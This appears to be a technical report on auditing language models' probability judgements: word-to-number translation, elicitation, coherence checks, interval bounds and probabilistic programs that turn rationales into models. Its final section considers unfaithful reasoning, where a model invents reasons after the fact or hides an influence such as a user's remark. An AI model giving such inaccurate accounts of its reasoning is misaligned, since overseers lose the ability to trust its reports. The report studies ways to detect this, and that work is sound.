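Models have become much better at interpreting probability words. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) found that these words had very little influence on GPT-2 and a similar model until researchers trained the models on the task. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 newer models to give each of 11 expressions a number from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and nearly always gave the expected values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

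The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Apart from the three fixed points, models tended to give higher numbers than people. The gap was about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues consider this only suggestive. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' averages to about 96. A translator who computes "unlikely" as 100 minus "likely" will therefore match the models' averages more closely than the human ones.

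Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave the model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four small models did worse than this. An auditor can run this test with little effort before relying on a model to translate words into numbers. Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers steadier, but it sometimes introduced new errors. One model rated "almost certain" at 1% because it had started to estimate how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

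These tests presented each word alone, but in a rationale the word is attached to a claim. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave the same phrase a higher number when they treated the claim as true. In an audit, the translator's own assessment of a claim can therefore enter the extracted model through the number assigned to "likely". Replacing the claim with a placeholder would prevent this but would also remove the context that a human reader uses.

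Surveys of probability words help even less with "a strong sign", which describes how far the evidence should move the odds. Petridis and colleagues did not test comparative phrases, but they note that "more likely" could describe a rise from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 90%. Converting these to odds gives likelihood ratios of about 1.6 and 13.5. For such phrases, the translator usually has to obtain the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, then divide the first by the second.

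### Asking a model for the probabilities

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on judgements of this kind in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. They derived 210 short inferences from an existing test of commonsense reasoning. One has the premise "There was an accident on the highway" and the conclusion "Traffic was worse than usual". For each inference, 25 to 30 people rated how likely the conclusion was given the premise. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each inference 30 times.

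Language models and people mostly agreed about conclusions that people found very likely or very unlikely. They diverged in between, because the language models rarely gave middling values. A second group of people reproduced the first group's ratings across the whole scale, so the divergence isn't just noise in the human data. Avoiding middling values can have a large effect on an extracted model. If people put the chance of some piece of evidence at 70% when a claim is true and 40% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.75. If a language model put those chances at 90% and 10%, the ratio would be 9.

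The models' repeated answers also varied much less than the answers of different people. An auditor who asks one model 30 times and treats the spread as the uncertainty will usually get too narrow a range. Pooling the eight models' answers brought the distribution closer to the human one, but it still differed from it more than the second human group's did. In a sample of 30 inferences, Kamath and colleagues found no case in which a higher reasoning setting significantly changed a model's median rating.

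Human ratings are not the truth about highways, however. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, compared models' numbers with published ones. They took 80 Bayesian networks from the academic literature, kept the variables and arrows, removed the probabilities and asked language models to fill them in. They tried two ways of asking:

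- *One state at a time.* The model gets a separate question for each value of a variable, such as "given that the person smokes, what is the probability of lung cancer?" and then the same for no lung cancer. The program divides each reply by their sum, so replies of 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.67 and 0.33.
- *The whole distribution at once.* The model returns all the probabilities in one reply. This takes fewer queries, but each number can influence the ones after it.

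Nafar and colleagues scored the results by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far an estimated distribution q is from the true distribution p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

A perfect estimate scores 0. If the true chance of an event is 20%, an estimate of 40% scores 0.13, an estimate of 50% scores 0.28 and an estimate of 1% scores 0.62. Misplaced confidence raises the score sharply, so a *uniform* distribution, which gives every outcome the same probability, is hard to beat without real knowledge.

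The uniform distribution was the best of the simple baselines, ahead of random numbers and a language model given questions with randomly swapped variable names (for instance, the chance of a long construction time given lung cancer). All the models without extended reasoning beat the uniform distribution with both ways of asking. Asking about one state at a time gave the lower median error for seven of the eight models. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts, which fits Kamath and colleagues' finding that extra reasoning does not improve these judgements.

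The worst method used the probability that the model assigned to a word such as "True" as the next word of its reply, instead of asking it for a number. This method scored worse than random numbers. The probability measures how likely the model is to write a word, which also depends on phrasing and on the other words it could have used. An auditor with access to a model's internal probabilities should therefore not assume that they are its underlying estimate of how likely an event is.

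Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks whose true probabilities were near 0 or 1 and worst on those with more even probabilities, a sign of overconfidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern. All the models had trouble with a network about industrial dust explosions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their training data may have included some of the published networks, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do on an unfamiliar subject.

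A few real cases can improve elicited numbers a great deal. Nafar and colleagues treated each elicited probability q as if it came from α imaginary observations and added the real ones. If c of n real cases had the outcome, the combined estimate is:

(αq + c) / (α + n)

Suppose a language model estimates a 60% chance that a project that slips had a good beta, but only one of the five such projects in the company's records had one. With α = 10, the combined estimate is (6 + 1) / 15, or 47%. With samples of 3 to 30 cases, starting from the language model's numbers was clearly better than starting from a uniform distribution. Once an auditor mixes in records, though, a mismatch can reflect the records as well as inconsistency among the language model's own judgements.

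### Checking that the numbers fit together

The probabilities of related events must follow certain rules. The chance that a label applies and the chance that it does not must sum to 1. If exactly one of X, Y and Z applies, the chance of "Y or Z" must equal the chance of Y plus the chance of Z. Numbers that satisfy all such rules are *coherent*, and an auditor can check for coherence without knowing the right answers.

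Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran these checks on 160 items with three possible labels each. For example, a passage might support a statement, contradict it or leave it open. They tested Jev, a commercial model that replies with a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from its next-word probabilities for "yes" and "no" and from numbers it wrote. The table gives the average distance from the value each rule requires.

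| Rule | Jev | Qwen, next word | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X) + P(not X) = 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| P(X) + P(Y or Z) = 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 | not tested |
| P(Y or Z) = P(Y) + P(Z) | 0.138 | 0.158 | not tested |
| P(X) + P(Y) + P(Z) = 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 | not tested |

Next-word probabilities again did poorly, with Qwen rejecting both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When it wrote its probabilities as numbers, it more often accepted both. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from how the researcher extracts a probability, so an audit should report its extraction method. Jev did better on negation, but when it gave each of the three labels a separate probability, the three summed to 1.14 on average.

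Rescaling such numbers, as Nafar and colleagues' method does, makes them sum to 1 but doesn't remove the underlying disagreement. Li and colleagues also asked Jev to choose among the three labels in a single question. The probabilities it gave when asked about each label separately differed from the single-question probabilities by 0.091 on average, and by 0.096 after rescaling. The auditor should record how far the replies' sum was from 1 before rescaling them.

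A language model's probability judgements may look more coherent if it can refer to its earlier answers. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 questions about the 2020 US election that 553 people had answered. For each state, the probabilities of a Trump win and a Biden win should sum to 1. The sums were off by 0.248 on average for people and by 0.00004 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 had access to its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so it could have subtracted its earlier answer from 100. It was less coherent on harder questions. It rated "A and B" as more probable than A or B alone in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for people, and made the corresponding error with "A or B" in 18.7%, compared with 57.5%. An auditor can keep earlier answers from influencing later ones by following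 *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), which elicits each judgement independently and combines them afterwards.

The software project allows a similar test. If the language model gives the base rate and departure rates used earlier (60%, 20% and 40%), its probability that a project ships after such a departure must be 43%. The auditor can ask for this probability in a separate conversation. If the language model answers 60%, at least one of its four numbers must change before the extracted model can represent its opinion.

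### Coherent but uninformative

Passing these checks takes no knowledge of the subject. A model that gave every label in Li and colleagues' test a probability of 1/3, and every negation or pair of labels 2/3, would satisfy every rule in the table without using the passages. In the software project, a model could assign a probability of 1/2 to the beta going well whether or not the project ships. Those probabilities are also coherent, but the likelihood ratio is 1, so the beta has no effect on the answer.

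A Bayesian network is coherent as long as each set of conditional probabilities sums to 1, even if the numbers are bad. If the translator reverses the ratio for the good beta, making it three times as common in projects that slip, the network is still coherent but returns odds of 0.75 / 3 = 0.25, or a 20% chance of shipping. Coherence checks therefore have to examine the separate replies before the network combines them.

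The auditor also needs evidence that the numbers vary with the facts. Imannezhad and colleagues checked that GPT-5 did not give even odds everywhere, and found that it favoured Biden by 39 points in Michigan and Trump by 84 points in Montana. Li and colleagues compared the label each model rated most probable with a reference label. The two matched on 64% of items for Jev and 56% for Qwen's next-word probabilities, compared with about a third for guessing. Comparing elicited numbers with a uniform distribution, as Nafar and colleagues did, serves the same purpose when true probabilities are available.

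### Carrying ranges through the calculation

People and models disagree about what a phrase means, so assigning each phrase a single number makes the result look more precise than the text is. The auditor can instead assign each phrase an interval before seeing the stated answer, then calculate the lowest and highest results that the intervals allow.

An invented rationale about a missing parcel might read, "The chances are about even that a neighbour has it. If so, the courier would probably have left a card, and otherwise probably not. There is a card." Kent's chart gives a range of probabilities for each of these verbal judgements. The lowest probability that a neighbour has the parcel comes from combining the lowest prior with the weakest evidence from the card, and the highest comes from combining the highest prior with the strongest evidence.

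| | Lowest result | Central values | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour has the parcel, before the card | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| A card, if a neighbour has it | 63% | 75% | 87% |
| A card, if not | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.58 | 2.5 | 4.35 |
| Posterior odds | 1.05 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Probability that a neighbour has it | 51% | 71% | 87% |

With a tolerance of five points, a stated answer of 60% does not match the central result of 71%, but it is well within the range of possible results. A stated answer of 95% is outside that range, so no choice of numbers within Kent's ranges can produce it. If the stated answer is a phrase, such as "probably", the auditor assigns it an interval too and checks whether the two intervals overlap.

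In larger networks it may not be obvious which ends to combine. If all the variables are yes-or-no and each phrase sets one probability, the auditor can run the network with every combination of endpoints and keep the lowest and highest results. This works because raising one probability while holding the others fixed can only move the answer in one direction. The method takes eight runs for three phrases and 1,024 for ten.

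When a phrase appears twice, it may not stand for the same probability each time. Suppose the courier would "probably" leave a card whether or not a neighbour took the parcel. If "probably" means the same both times, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the card is no evidence about the neighbour. If the two uses can take different values within the phrase's range, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.38. Several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* found that individuals use such words consistently, even though they differ from one another, which supports giving both uses the same value. Other studies dispute this consistency, because a person's reading can change with context. The auditor can calculate the result both ways. When one phrase sets several numbers, the auditor can also try values between the ends of its range, because the highest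 or lowest result may occur there.

Ranges can also become too wide to be useful. With even prior odds, two signs as strong as the card in favour of a claim and two equally strong signs against it can give any probability from 12% to 88%. Nearly every stated answer would fall in that range, so a match would be very weak evidence. The auditor could draw values at random from within the ranges to see which results are typical, but would have to assume how probable each value is. Wintle and colleagues' survey offers a starting point for that assumption, because it records a lowest, a highest and a best estimate for each phrase.

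## Writing a rationale as a probabilistic program

So far, each reason has been a single factor in the calculation. This is enough when each reason bears directly on the claim, but a rationale may also describe one setback causing another, or a player who was strong but not trying. A probabilistic program can represent such relations. It is an ordinary program that can also make random choices and condition on evidence, usually with a command called `observe` (Garg, Geh and colleagues, *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*).

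### Possible worlds, evidence and a query

The rationale about the software project takes ten lines:

```
ships = flip(0.6)              # six in ten ship on time
if ships:
    engineer_left = flip(0.2)
    good_beta = flip(0.6)
else:
    engineer_left = flip(0.4)  # twice as common
    good_beta = flip(0.2)      # a third as common
observe(engineer_left)
observe(good_beta)
return ships
```

The command `flip(0.6)` comes out true 60% of the time. Each run of the first seven lines produces one *possible world*, a complete account of whether the project shipped, whether the engineer left and how the beta went. There are eight such worlds, and the program gives each a probability:

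| | Ships | Slips |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer left, good beta | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Engineer left, bad beta | 0.048 | 0.128 |
| Engineer stayed, good beta | 0.288 | 0.048 |
| Engineer stayed, bad beta | 0.192 | 0.192 |

The two `observe` lines rule out every world outside the first row. The last line, the *query*, computes the fraction of the remaining probability in worlds where the project ships, which is 0.072 / 0.104, or 69% as before.

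A computer can add up a table this small exactly. For larger programs, the simplest method is *rejection sampling*, which runs the program many times and discards every run that conflicts with the evidence. Here, 1,000 runs would leave only about 104, giving an estimate with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, sampling error alone could make a match look like a mismatch. Cutting the standard error to one point would take about 20,000 runs in total.

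The program also needs numbers that the rationale does not contain, because `flip` takes rates and the rationale gives only their ratios. The choice of rates does not affect the 69%, but it does affect other answers, such as what the chances would have been if the beta had gone badly. Beta rates of 60% and 20% give 27%, while rates of 30% and 10% give 37%. The program returns either figure without indicating that the rationale does not determine the answer, so the auditor should mark which numbers come from the rationale and check that the query does not depend on the others.

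Dependencies are easier to see in the program. The lines that set `good_beta` do not use `engineer_left`, and this omission is the independence assumption. If, according to the rationale, the departed engineer had run the beta, the translator could put a second `if` around those lines, with different rates for projects that had lost their engineer.

### Programs about the world and programs about the text

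The ten lines above form a *world program*. Its variables stand for things the rationale is about: a project, an engineer, a beta. Researchers also use "probabilistic program" for a *step program*, whose variables stand for the sentences of the rationale. A step program for the same text might look like this:

```
step1 = flip(0.9)    # "Six in ten such projects ship on time"
step2 = flip(0.9)    # "A lead engineer left, ..."
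step3 = flip(0.9)    # "The beta went well, ..."
if step1 and step2 and step3:
    return "55%"
else:
    raise error
```

If 0.9 is the probability that each sentence is true, this program returns "55%" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. That is the chance that all three sentences are true, not the chance that the project ships. The program copies the stated answer into the `return` line without combining the base rate with the likelihood ratios, so a rationale that ended in "95%" would get the same score. A step program of this form therefore cannot detect the mismatch between 55% and 69%.

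The two programs also respond differently to more evidence. Suppose the rationale adds that the project met its last milestone, which is twice as common in projects that ship as in projects that don't. In the world program, the odds double to 4.5, and the probability of shipping rises to 82%. The step program now has one more sentence that could be false, so its result falls from 0.73 to 0.66.

Two other methods share the name but are meant to improve a model's output, not to translate a rationale into a program about the world or about its steps. Garg and colleagues take ordinary code that a language model wrote to solve a problem and turn some of its digits and operators into random variables, using the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives. They can then sample variants of the code without running the model again. *PPDL* (2026) describes a language for chains of calls to language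 models and other tools. Its `factor` command scores intermediate results, for instance with a second model as judge, and the scores determine the probability of each possible run.

### From sentences to conditions and queries

Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, proposed using language models to write world programs, an approach they call *rational meaning construction*. A language model translates sentences into code, and a separate inference program does the reasoning. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on source code, to translate sentences into Church, a probabilistic programming language. Statements of fact become `condition` commands, which work like `observe`, and questions become `query` commands. New concepts, such as "the faculty team", become definitions that later sentences can use.

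The main example from Wong, Grand and colleagues is a tug-of-war tournament, for which they wrote the underlying model by hand. Each player has a fixed strength, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and a laziness between 0 and 1 that sets how often the player slacks off. The prompt gave Codex this model and a few sample translations. Codex then translated a story in which Josh beats Lio and Alex, both individually and as a team. From 1,000 simulated tournaments consistent with the story, Church estimated that Josh's strength was a little less than one standard deviation above average and that a newcomer, Gabe, had a 23.9% chance of beating him.

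If we then learn that Gabe beat Josh, the win is weak evidence that Gabe is strong when Josh often slacks off, and much stronger evidence when Josh rarely does. A list of separate likelihood ratios would not capture this, because the strength of one piece of evidence depends on another.

World programs can also combine uncertain reasons with strict logic. In another example, Charlie has two known children, Avery and Blake, and a grandchild, Dana. Either child could be Dana's parent. Learning that Blake has two children makes Blake the more likely parent, but learning that Dana is an only child rules Blake out. A logic solver can rule Blake out but can't handle the earlier shift in probability.

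The translation involves many small decisions. Codex turned "pretty strong" into a strength above 60, which about 31% of players in the model have. It turned "real slackers" into a laziness above 0.9 and "several of the faculty" into three or more. Wong, Grand and colleagues acknowledge that the number chosen for a phrase like "a propensity to slack off" is arbitrary. Codex also left out anything the model had no variable for. "Even working as a team" suggests that Lio and Alex coordinated well, but the code records only that they lost.

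These examples were meant as illustrations and do not show how often such translations are right. For an audit, if the model is written by hand in advance, the translator cannot change its structure to fit the stated answer. But writing the model takes work, and the calculation leaves out any reason the model cannot represent.

### A new model for each question

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, removed the need for a hand-written model of each subject. Their *Model Synthesis Architecture* has a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, write a new program for each question in a language called WebPPL. One of their stories says that Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match of a tug-of-war, which limited Kay's pulling from then on. The system handles it in four stages:

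1. *Parsing.* The language model turns the sentence into a condition, `pulled_muscle_in_shoulder_in_match`, for Kay and match 1. Nothing defines this function yet.
2. *Background.* The language model writes eight descriptions, in English, of how the relevant factors interact, each with a list of which factor depends on which. It then scores them and keeps the best. The one for Kay's match says that such injuries are rare and weaken a player in later matches.
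3. *Programming.* The language model writes the missing functions. In this case, a player has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match and afterwards pulls at 70% of normal strength.
4. *Inference.* WebPPL runs the program by rejection sampling and answers the questions.

Neither the 5% nor the 70% is in the story. The language model made them up, as a person reading the story might.

Wong, Collins and colleagues compared the programs' answers with people's. The stories described tournaments in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story came with eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or accuracy in particular matches, and the results of future matches. People gave five answers to each question to show how uncertain they were.

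| Experiment | What the text explained | People | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The relevant factors and how they interact | 78 | 18 |
| 2 | The main factors, but not how they interact | 80 | 18 |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, plus a new detail written by another participant | 20 | 9 |

In all three experiments, the programs' average answers correlated with people's about as well as two halves of the participants correlated with each other. The programs were generally closer to people than Llama alone was, with or without a chain of thought, except in biathlon, where they did about equally well. The difference was largest in experiment 3, where the new details included injuries and energy drinks. Llama alone tended to overreact to surprises. In one canoeing story, athlete A was usually on the winning side against athlete C but lost once. People judged C to be weaker than average, while Llama,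 with or without a chain of thought, rated C as particularly strong.

Running an explicit model probably helped, because it weighs one odd result against all the others. But some of the advantage may come from the examples in the system's prompt. When the system wrote a program for one sport, its prompt included finished programs for the other two, and canoe racing has nearly the same structure as tug-of-war. Llama on its own saw only the instructions and the story. Wong, Collins and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which they expect would do better on these questions and might write better programs too.

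A program's answers can agree with people's even if the program mistranslates the description, and inspection of the code turned up errors. Some descriptions said that a team's speed was the average of its members' speeds, but the program did not average them. Programs often mishandled injuries that affected only later matches, until the researchers supplied functions for "before" and "after". The system did not catch such errors because it accepted the first program that ran and returned answers.

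An auditor could adapt this architecture by giving it the rationale in place of the story. Experiment 1 is the closest precedent, because its text already explains how the factors interact and the program mostly transcribes that explanation. The background stage adds premises that the rationale does not contain, so the auditor should leave it out or list what it adds. The auditor also needs a stricter test than whether the program runs, such as removing each reason in turn and checking whether the result moves in the direction the rationale implies. For example, removing the good beta should lower the project's chance of shipping, and it does, from 69% to 43%. If the chance had stayed the same, the translation would have lost that reason.

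Writing several programs for the same rationale would show how much the result depends on the translator. Wong, Collins and colleagues wrote ten programs for each story and found that the programs varied less than people's judgements did. The programs tended to copy the examples in the prompt, so ten similar translations may share a mistake.

In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues also keep several programs, but weight them by evidence. Each hypothesis is a short English description with a Python program that implements it. A hypothesis gains weight if its description is short and its program fits the examples so far, and a language model revises the hypotheses as new examples arrive. The method was tested on 250 tasks in which people had to work out a rule for transforming lists of numbers. It matched how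 hard people found each task more closely than an earlier system did, while proposing five hypotheses at a time compared with the earlier system's 500,000. An auditor could keep rival translations of a rationale in the same way, but a rationale rarely comes with examples to test them on, so the weights would have to come from how well each program fits the wording.

It would be a mistake to weight the translations by how well they reproduce the stated answer, because different programs can produce the same answer. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, work backwards from answers for a different purpose. They study wrong answers to puzzles in which people infer a rule for transforming coloured grids. A language model edits a program for the correct rule, and the researchers keep the edited versions that produce the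 wrong answer a person gave. They reproduced 49% of the wrong attempts, and half of the wrong answers they could reproduce matched at least two programs. In one case, a program that picked out a fixed colour instead of the least common one gave the same grid as a program with a further change, so the answer alone could not show which rule the person had used.

### Copper: the steps as random variables

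*CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs* (Richardson, Feng and colleagues) introduces Copper, a small language for writing step programs. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.) Each step becomes a Boolean (true-or-false) variable with a probability of being true. Dependencies become `if` statements, so the program reaches a step only if the steps it relies on came out true. The program returns the answer, or raises an exception (an error that interrupts the normal run) if a step fails.

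Their first example asks whether the members of The Police, a rock band, could perform lawful arrests. The language model's chain of thought has three steps:

| Step | Token likelihood | Verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The members of The Police were musicians | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Only law enforcement officers perform lawful arrests of other people | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Based on this, the answer is no | 0.53 | 0.80 |
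| Product | 0.44 | 0.504 |

Copper accepts either a *token likelihood* or a verbal confidence. The token likelihood comes from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (words and word fragments) in the step. The verbal confidence is a number that the model wrote when asked.

The program returns "no" if all three steps are true and raises an exception otherwise. Copper finds the probability of each outcome by *weighted model counting*. It first translates the program into formulas:

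returns "no" ↔ P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ P₃

raises an exception ↔ ¬P₁ ∨ ¬P₂ ∨ ¬P₃

Three true-or-false variables have eight possible combinations. The weight of a combination is found by multiplying the probability of each variable that is true and one minus the probability of each variable that is false. The probability of an outcome is the total weight of the combinations that lead to it. Only one combination returns "no", and its weight is 0.86 × 0.96 × 0.53 = 0.4376. The weights of the other seven add up to 0.5624. To condition on evidence, Copper keeps only the combinations that fit the evidence, then divides the weight of those that lead to the outcome by the total weight of all those it kept. For example, if a user has confirmed the second step, the probability of "no" rises to 0.86 × 0.53, or 0.456.

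Thirty steps would give more than a billion combinations. Copper avoids listing them by compiling the formulas into a circuit that computes shared parts only once. The result is exact, without the noise of rejection sampling.

The 0.5624 is the probability that at least one step fails, not the probability that the answer is "yes", because "no" could still be right for some other reason. So if the numbers are probabilities that the steps are true, their product is a lower limit on the probability that "no" is correct. Using the verbal confidences, that limit is 50.4%, which is compatible with the model's stated confidence of 95%.

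#### Which step matters most

Copper also computes how much the result would change with each step's probability. For the token likelihoods, these sensitivities are 0.51, 0.46 and 0.83, so raising the third step's probability by 0.1 would raise the probability of "no" by 0.083. In a single chain, each sensitivity is the product of the other steps' probabilities. The result is therefore always most sensitive to the step with the lowest probability, which a reader could find without running anything. The calculation is more informative when the program branches or several steps rely on the same earlier one.

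Richardson and colleagues want to use these sensitivities to measure robustness, meaning how far the numbers must change before the program's answer changes. In their second example, they prompted a model to argue for more than one answer to "Would a sea kayak fit into a normal car?" The argument for "no" has three steps: kayaks are 14 to 18 feet long, most cars have 6 to 8 feet of interior length, so the answer is no. The argument for "yes" has two steps: some cars have roof racks that can carry kayaks, so the answer is yes.

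| Argument | Step likelihoods | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.839, 0.990, 0.951 | 0.927 | 0.790 |
| Yes | 0.921, 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.847 |

By product, "yes" wins. Raising the likelihood of the first step from 0.839 to just over 0.90 would be enough to reverse the order.

#### Why longer chains lose

The steps for "no" are slightly more likely on average, but there are three of them. Richardson and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a chain's log-likelihood ℓ equals its number of steps n times the average log-likelihood per step, m. Logarithms of probabilities below 1 are negative, so every extra step makes ℓ more negative. If chain 1 has the better average, it still gets the higher total only when

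n₁ / n₂ < |m₂| / |m₁|

For the kayak, the chain for "no" loses because it is 3 / 2 = 1.5 times as long as the chain for "yes". With an average of −0.0786 against −0.0828 for "yes", it could win only if it were no more than 1.05 times as long.

The score therefore depends on how the translator divides the text. A sentence that scores 0.9 as one step scores 0.81 if the translator splits it into two steps at 0.9 each. Some penalty for length is appropriate when the answer needs every step, because a longer proof has more places to go wrong, but not when the steps are separate reasons for the same conclusion, as with the project's good beta and its last milestone.

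The order of branches can matter even more. The program sketched for the kayak tests the argument for "no" first and tests the argument for "yes" only if the first fails. As written, it would return "no" 79% of the time, "yes" 18% of the time and an error 3% of the time, even though "yes" has the higher product when the two arguments are evaluated separately.

Combining several chains for the same answer also requires an assumption. Suppose a model writes one chain with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.2. If the program treats them as mutually exclusive, it adds the probabilities and gets 0.5, the chance that a single attempt produces one or the other. If it treats them as independent attempts, it gets 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, the chance that at least one succeeds. Copper can express both, and the translator has to choose which assumption to use.

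#### Replacing the product

Copper addresses the length problem with a command called `Factor`, which can combine step scores by rules other than multiplication. One rule averages their log-odds, so longer chains don't automatically score lower. Richardson and colleagues use it in a second version of the kayak example. The model gives its confidence in each answer, 0.4 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no", and then writes three scored steps for each. The program treats the confidences as prior probabilities and the averaged step scores as evidence.

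The averages are about 0.65 for "yes" and 0.75 for "no". If the program rescales the two confidences to sum to 1, "no" starts at 64% and ends at 67%. Nearly all of the result comes from the confidence the model stated before giving any reasons, much as the base score dominated in ArgLLMs. The step scores also cannot serve as a likelihood ratio, because the program compares the likelihood of one text under "yes" with that of a different text under "no".

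Richardson and colleagues describe their case studies as ongoing. They report that programs of this form have larger robustness margins than programs that use likelihoods alone, but they give no figures or accuracy results. For now, Copper offers a precise way to state the assumptions behind a chain-of-thought score, but there is no evidence that the scores identify bad reasoning.

#### Errors that carry over

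A step that follows from a mistake is likely to be mistaken too, even if the language model writes it confidently. *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, by Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues, treats the correctness of the steps as a *hidden Markov model*. Each step has a hidden state, correct or incorrect, which depends on the state of the step before it. The only observation for each step is a confidence score. The forward-backward algorithm then uses the scores of all the steps, including later ones, to compute the probability that each step is correct.

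As a made-up example, suppose that a step is correct 95% of the time after a correct step but 10% of the time after an incorrect one, and that high confidence is three times as common for correct steps as for incorrect ones. A highly confident step that follows a correct one is then 98% likely to be correct. If the earlier step has only an even chance of being correct, that probability falls to 77%.

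Saravanakumar and colleagues report that this method reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 76% compared with the best simple rule on two sets of mathematics problems. Using the results to decide when the model should reconsider raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points but doubled the number of tokens used. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for Copper, but it comes from mathematics, where steps are right or wrong, while a sentence such as "the beta went well" can be true and still be weak evidence.

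### Likely words and likely facts

A token likelihood measures how expected a piece of text was, given the text before it. Richardson and colleagues prove that if each step's number is the probability that the model would write that step next, the product is the probability that it would write the whole chain. This follows from the chain rule of probability:

P(s₁, s₂, s₃ | Q) = P(s₁ | Q) × P(s₂ | s₁, Q) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, Q)

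Here Q is the question and s₁ to s₃ are the steps. The formula measures how probable the text is, not whether the steps are true, and it holds only for the raw probabilities of whole steps. The kayak likelihoods are adjusted for the length of each step, so their product is not the probability of the chain. Without such an adjustment, a sentence of 15 tokens, each with probability 0.9, would have a likelihood of only 0.21.

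The statement that the members of The Police were musicians is true, but its likelihood is only 0.86 because the model could also have begun by calling them a rock band. The final step has a likelihood of 0.53, even though its conclusion is correct and follows from the previous two steps. A popular misconception in familiar words could have a higher likelihood than either step.

Likelihood does not measure relevance either. A model may well mention that some cars have roof racks that can carry a kayak, which is true but irrelevant to whether a kayak is inside the car. Verbal confidences at least concern the content of a step, though the model's 0.7 for the musicians is too low for such a well-known fact.

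In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) keep the text of a chain of thought fixed and attach an unknown label, true or false, to each step. Their search program starts from a guess at the labels and flips them one at a time. It favours sets of labels that, when placed after the chain of thought, increase the probability the language model assigns to both the labels and the correct final answer. If the chain contains a false step, marking it as false should make the correct answer easier to predict.

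They tested this with four small open models. On logic puzzles about fictional categories, 91% to 96% of the labels were right, compared with at most 69% when they prompted the models to judge the steps. On grade-school mathematics, the figures were 61% to 75%, compared with 57% to 70% for the best prompting method with each model. The method still relies on a model's likelihoods, but these are for a verdict on the step and for the answer, so unusual wording matters less.

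The search needs the correct answer, which an auditor usually does not have. Using the stated answer instead would favour labels that make that answer look well supported. Kim, Falet and colleagues therefore used the labels from the search to train a model that evaluates steps without being given any answer, and found it about as accurate as the search. The model's labels could replace token likelihoods in a step program, but they would not show how far a true step should move the odds.

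## When a mismatch counts as evidence of unfaithful reasoning

In the project example, the language model's reasons support a 69% chance of shipping, but it answered 55%. This mismatch has at least seven possible explanations. One is that the model had some other basis for its answer and made up the reasons afterwards. Under most of the others, the rationale could still be a fair description of how the model reached 55%.

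### Seven explanations for one gap

| Cause | How it could produce the gap | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | The translator overlooked a qualification elsewhere in the reply | Have someone else translate the same text |
| Wrong numbers | "Three times as common" was a loose way of expressing a ratio of about 1.6 | Run the extracted model over a range of values |
| Unstated premise | The model took this project to be harder than most | Ask for a base rate for this particular project |
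| Wrong independence assumption | A good beta means less once the lead engineer has left | Ask how common good betas are among projects that lost an engineer |
| Error in combining evidence | The model let one reason for and one against cancel out, and stayed near the base rate | Give the model its own numbers and a calculator |
| Sampling variation | The model usually says 65%, and this reply happened to be low | Ask again many times |
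| Concealed or misdescribed influence | The user had mentioned expecting a delay | Remove the remark and see whether the answer changes |

Only the last cause is clearly a failure of faithfulness. A model that weighed exactly the reasons it listed has described its process accurately, even if it weighed them badly. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tests whether models' stated probabilities fit their decisions, notes that a decision-maker can really hold beliefs that break the rules of probability.

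An unstated premise is harder to classify. Leaving it out makes a rationale unfaithful if the premise affected the answer and a reader could not have supplied it. Asking the model afterwards which premises it used is a weak test, since it may name one it never used.

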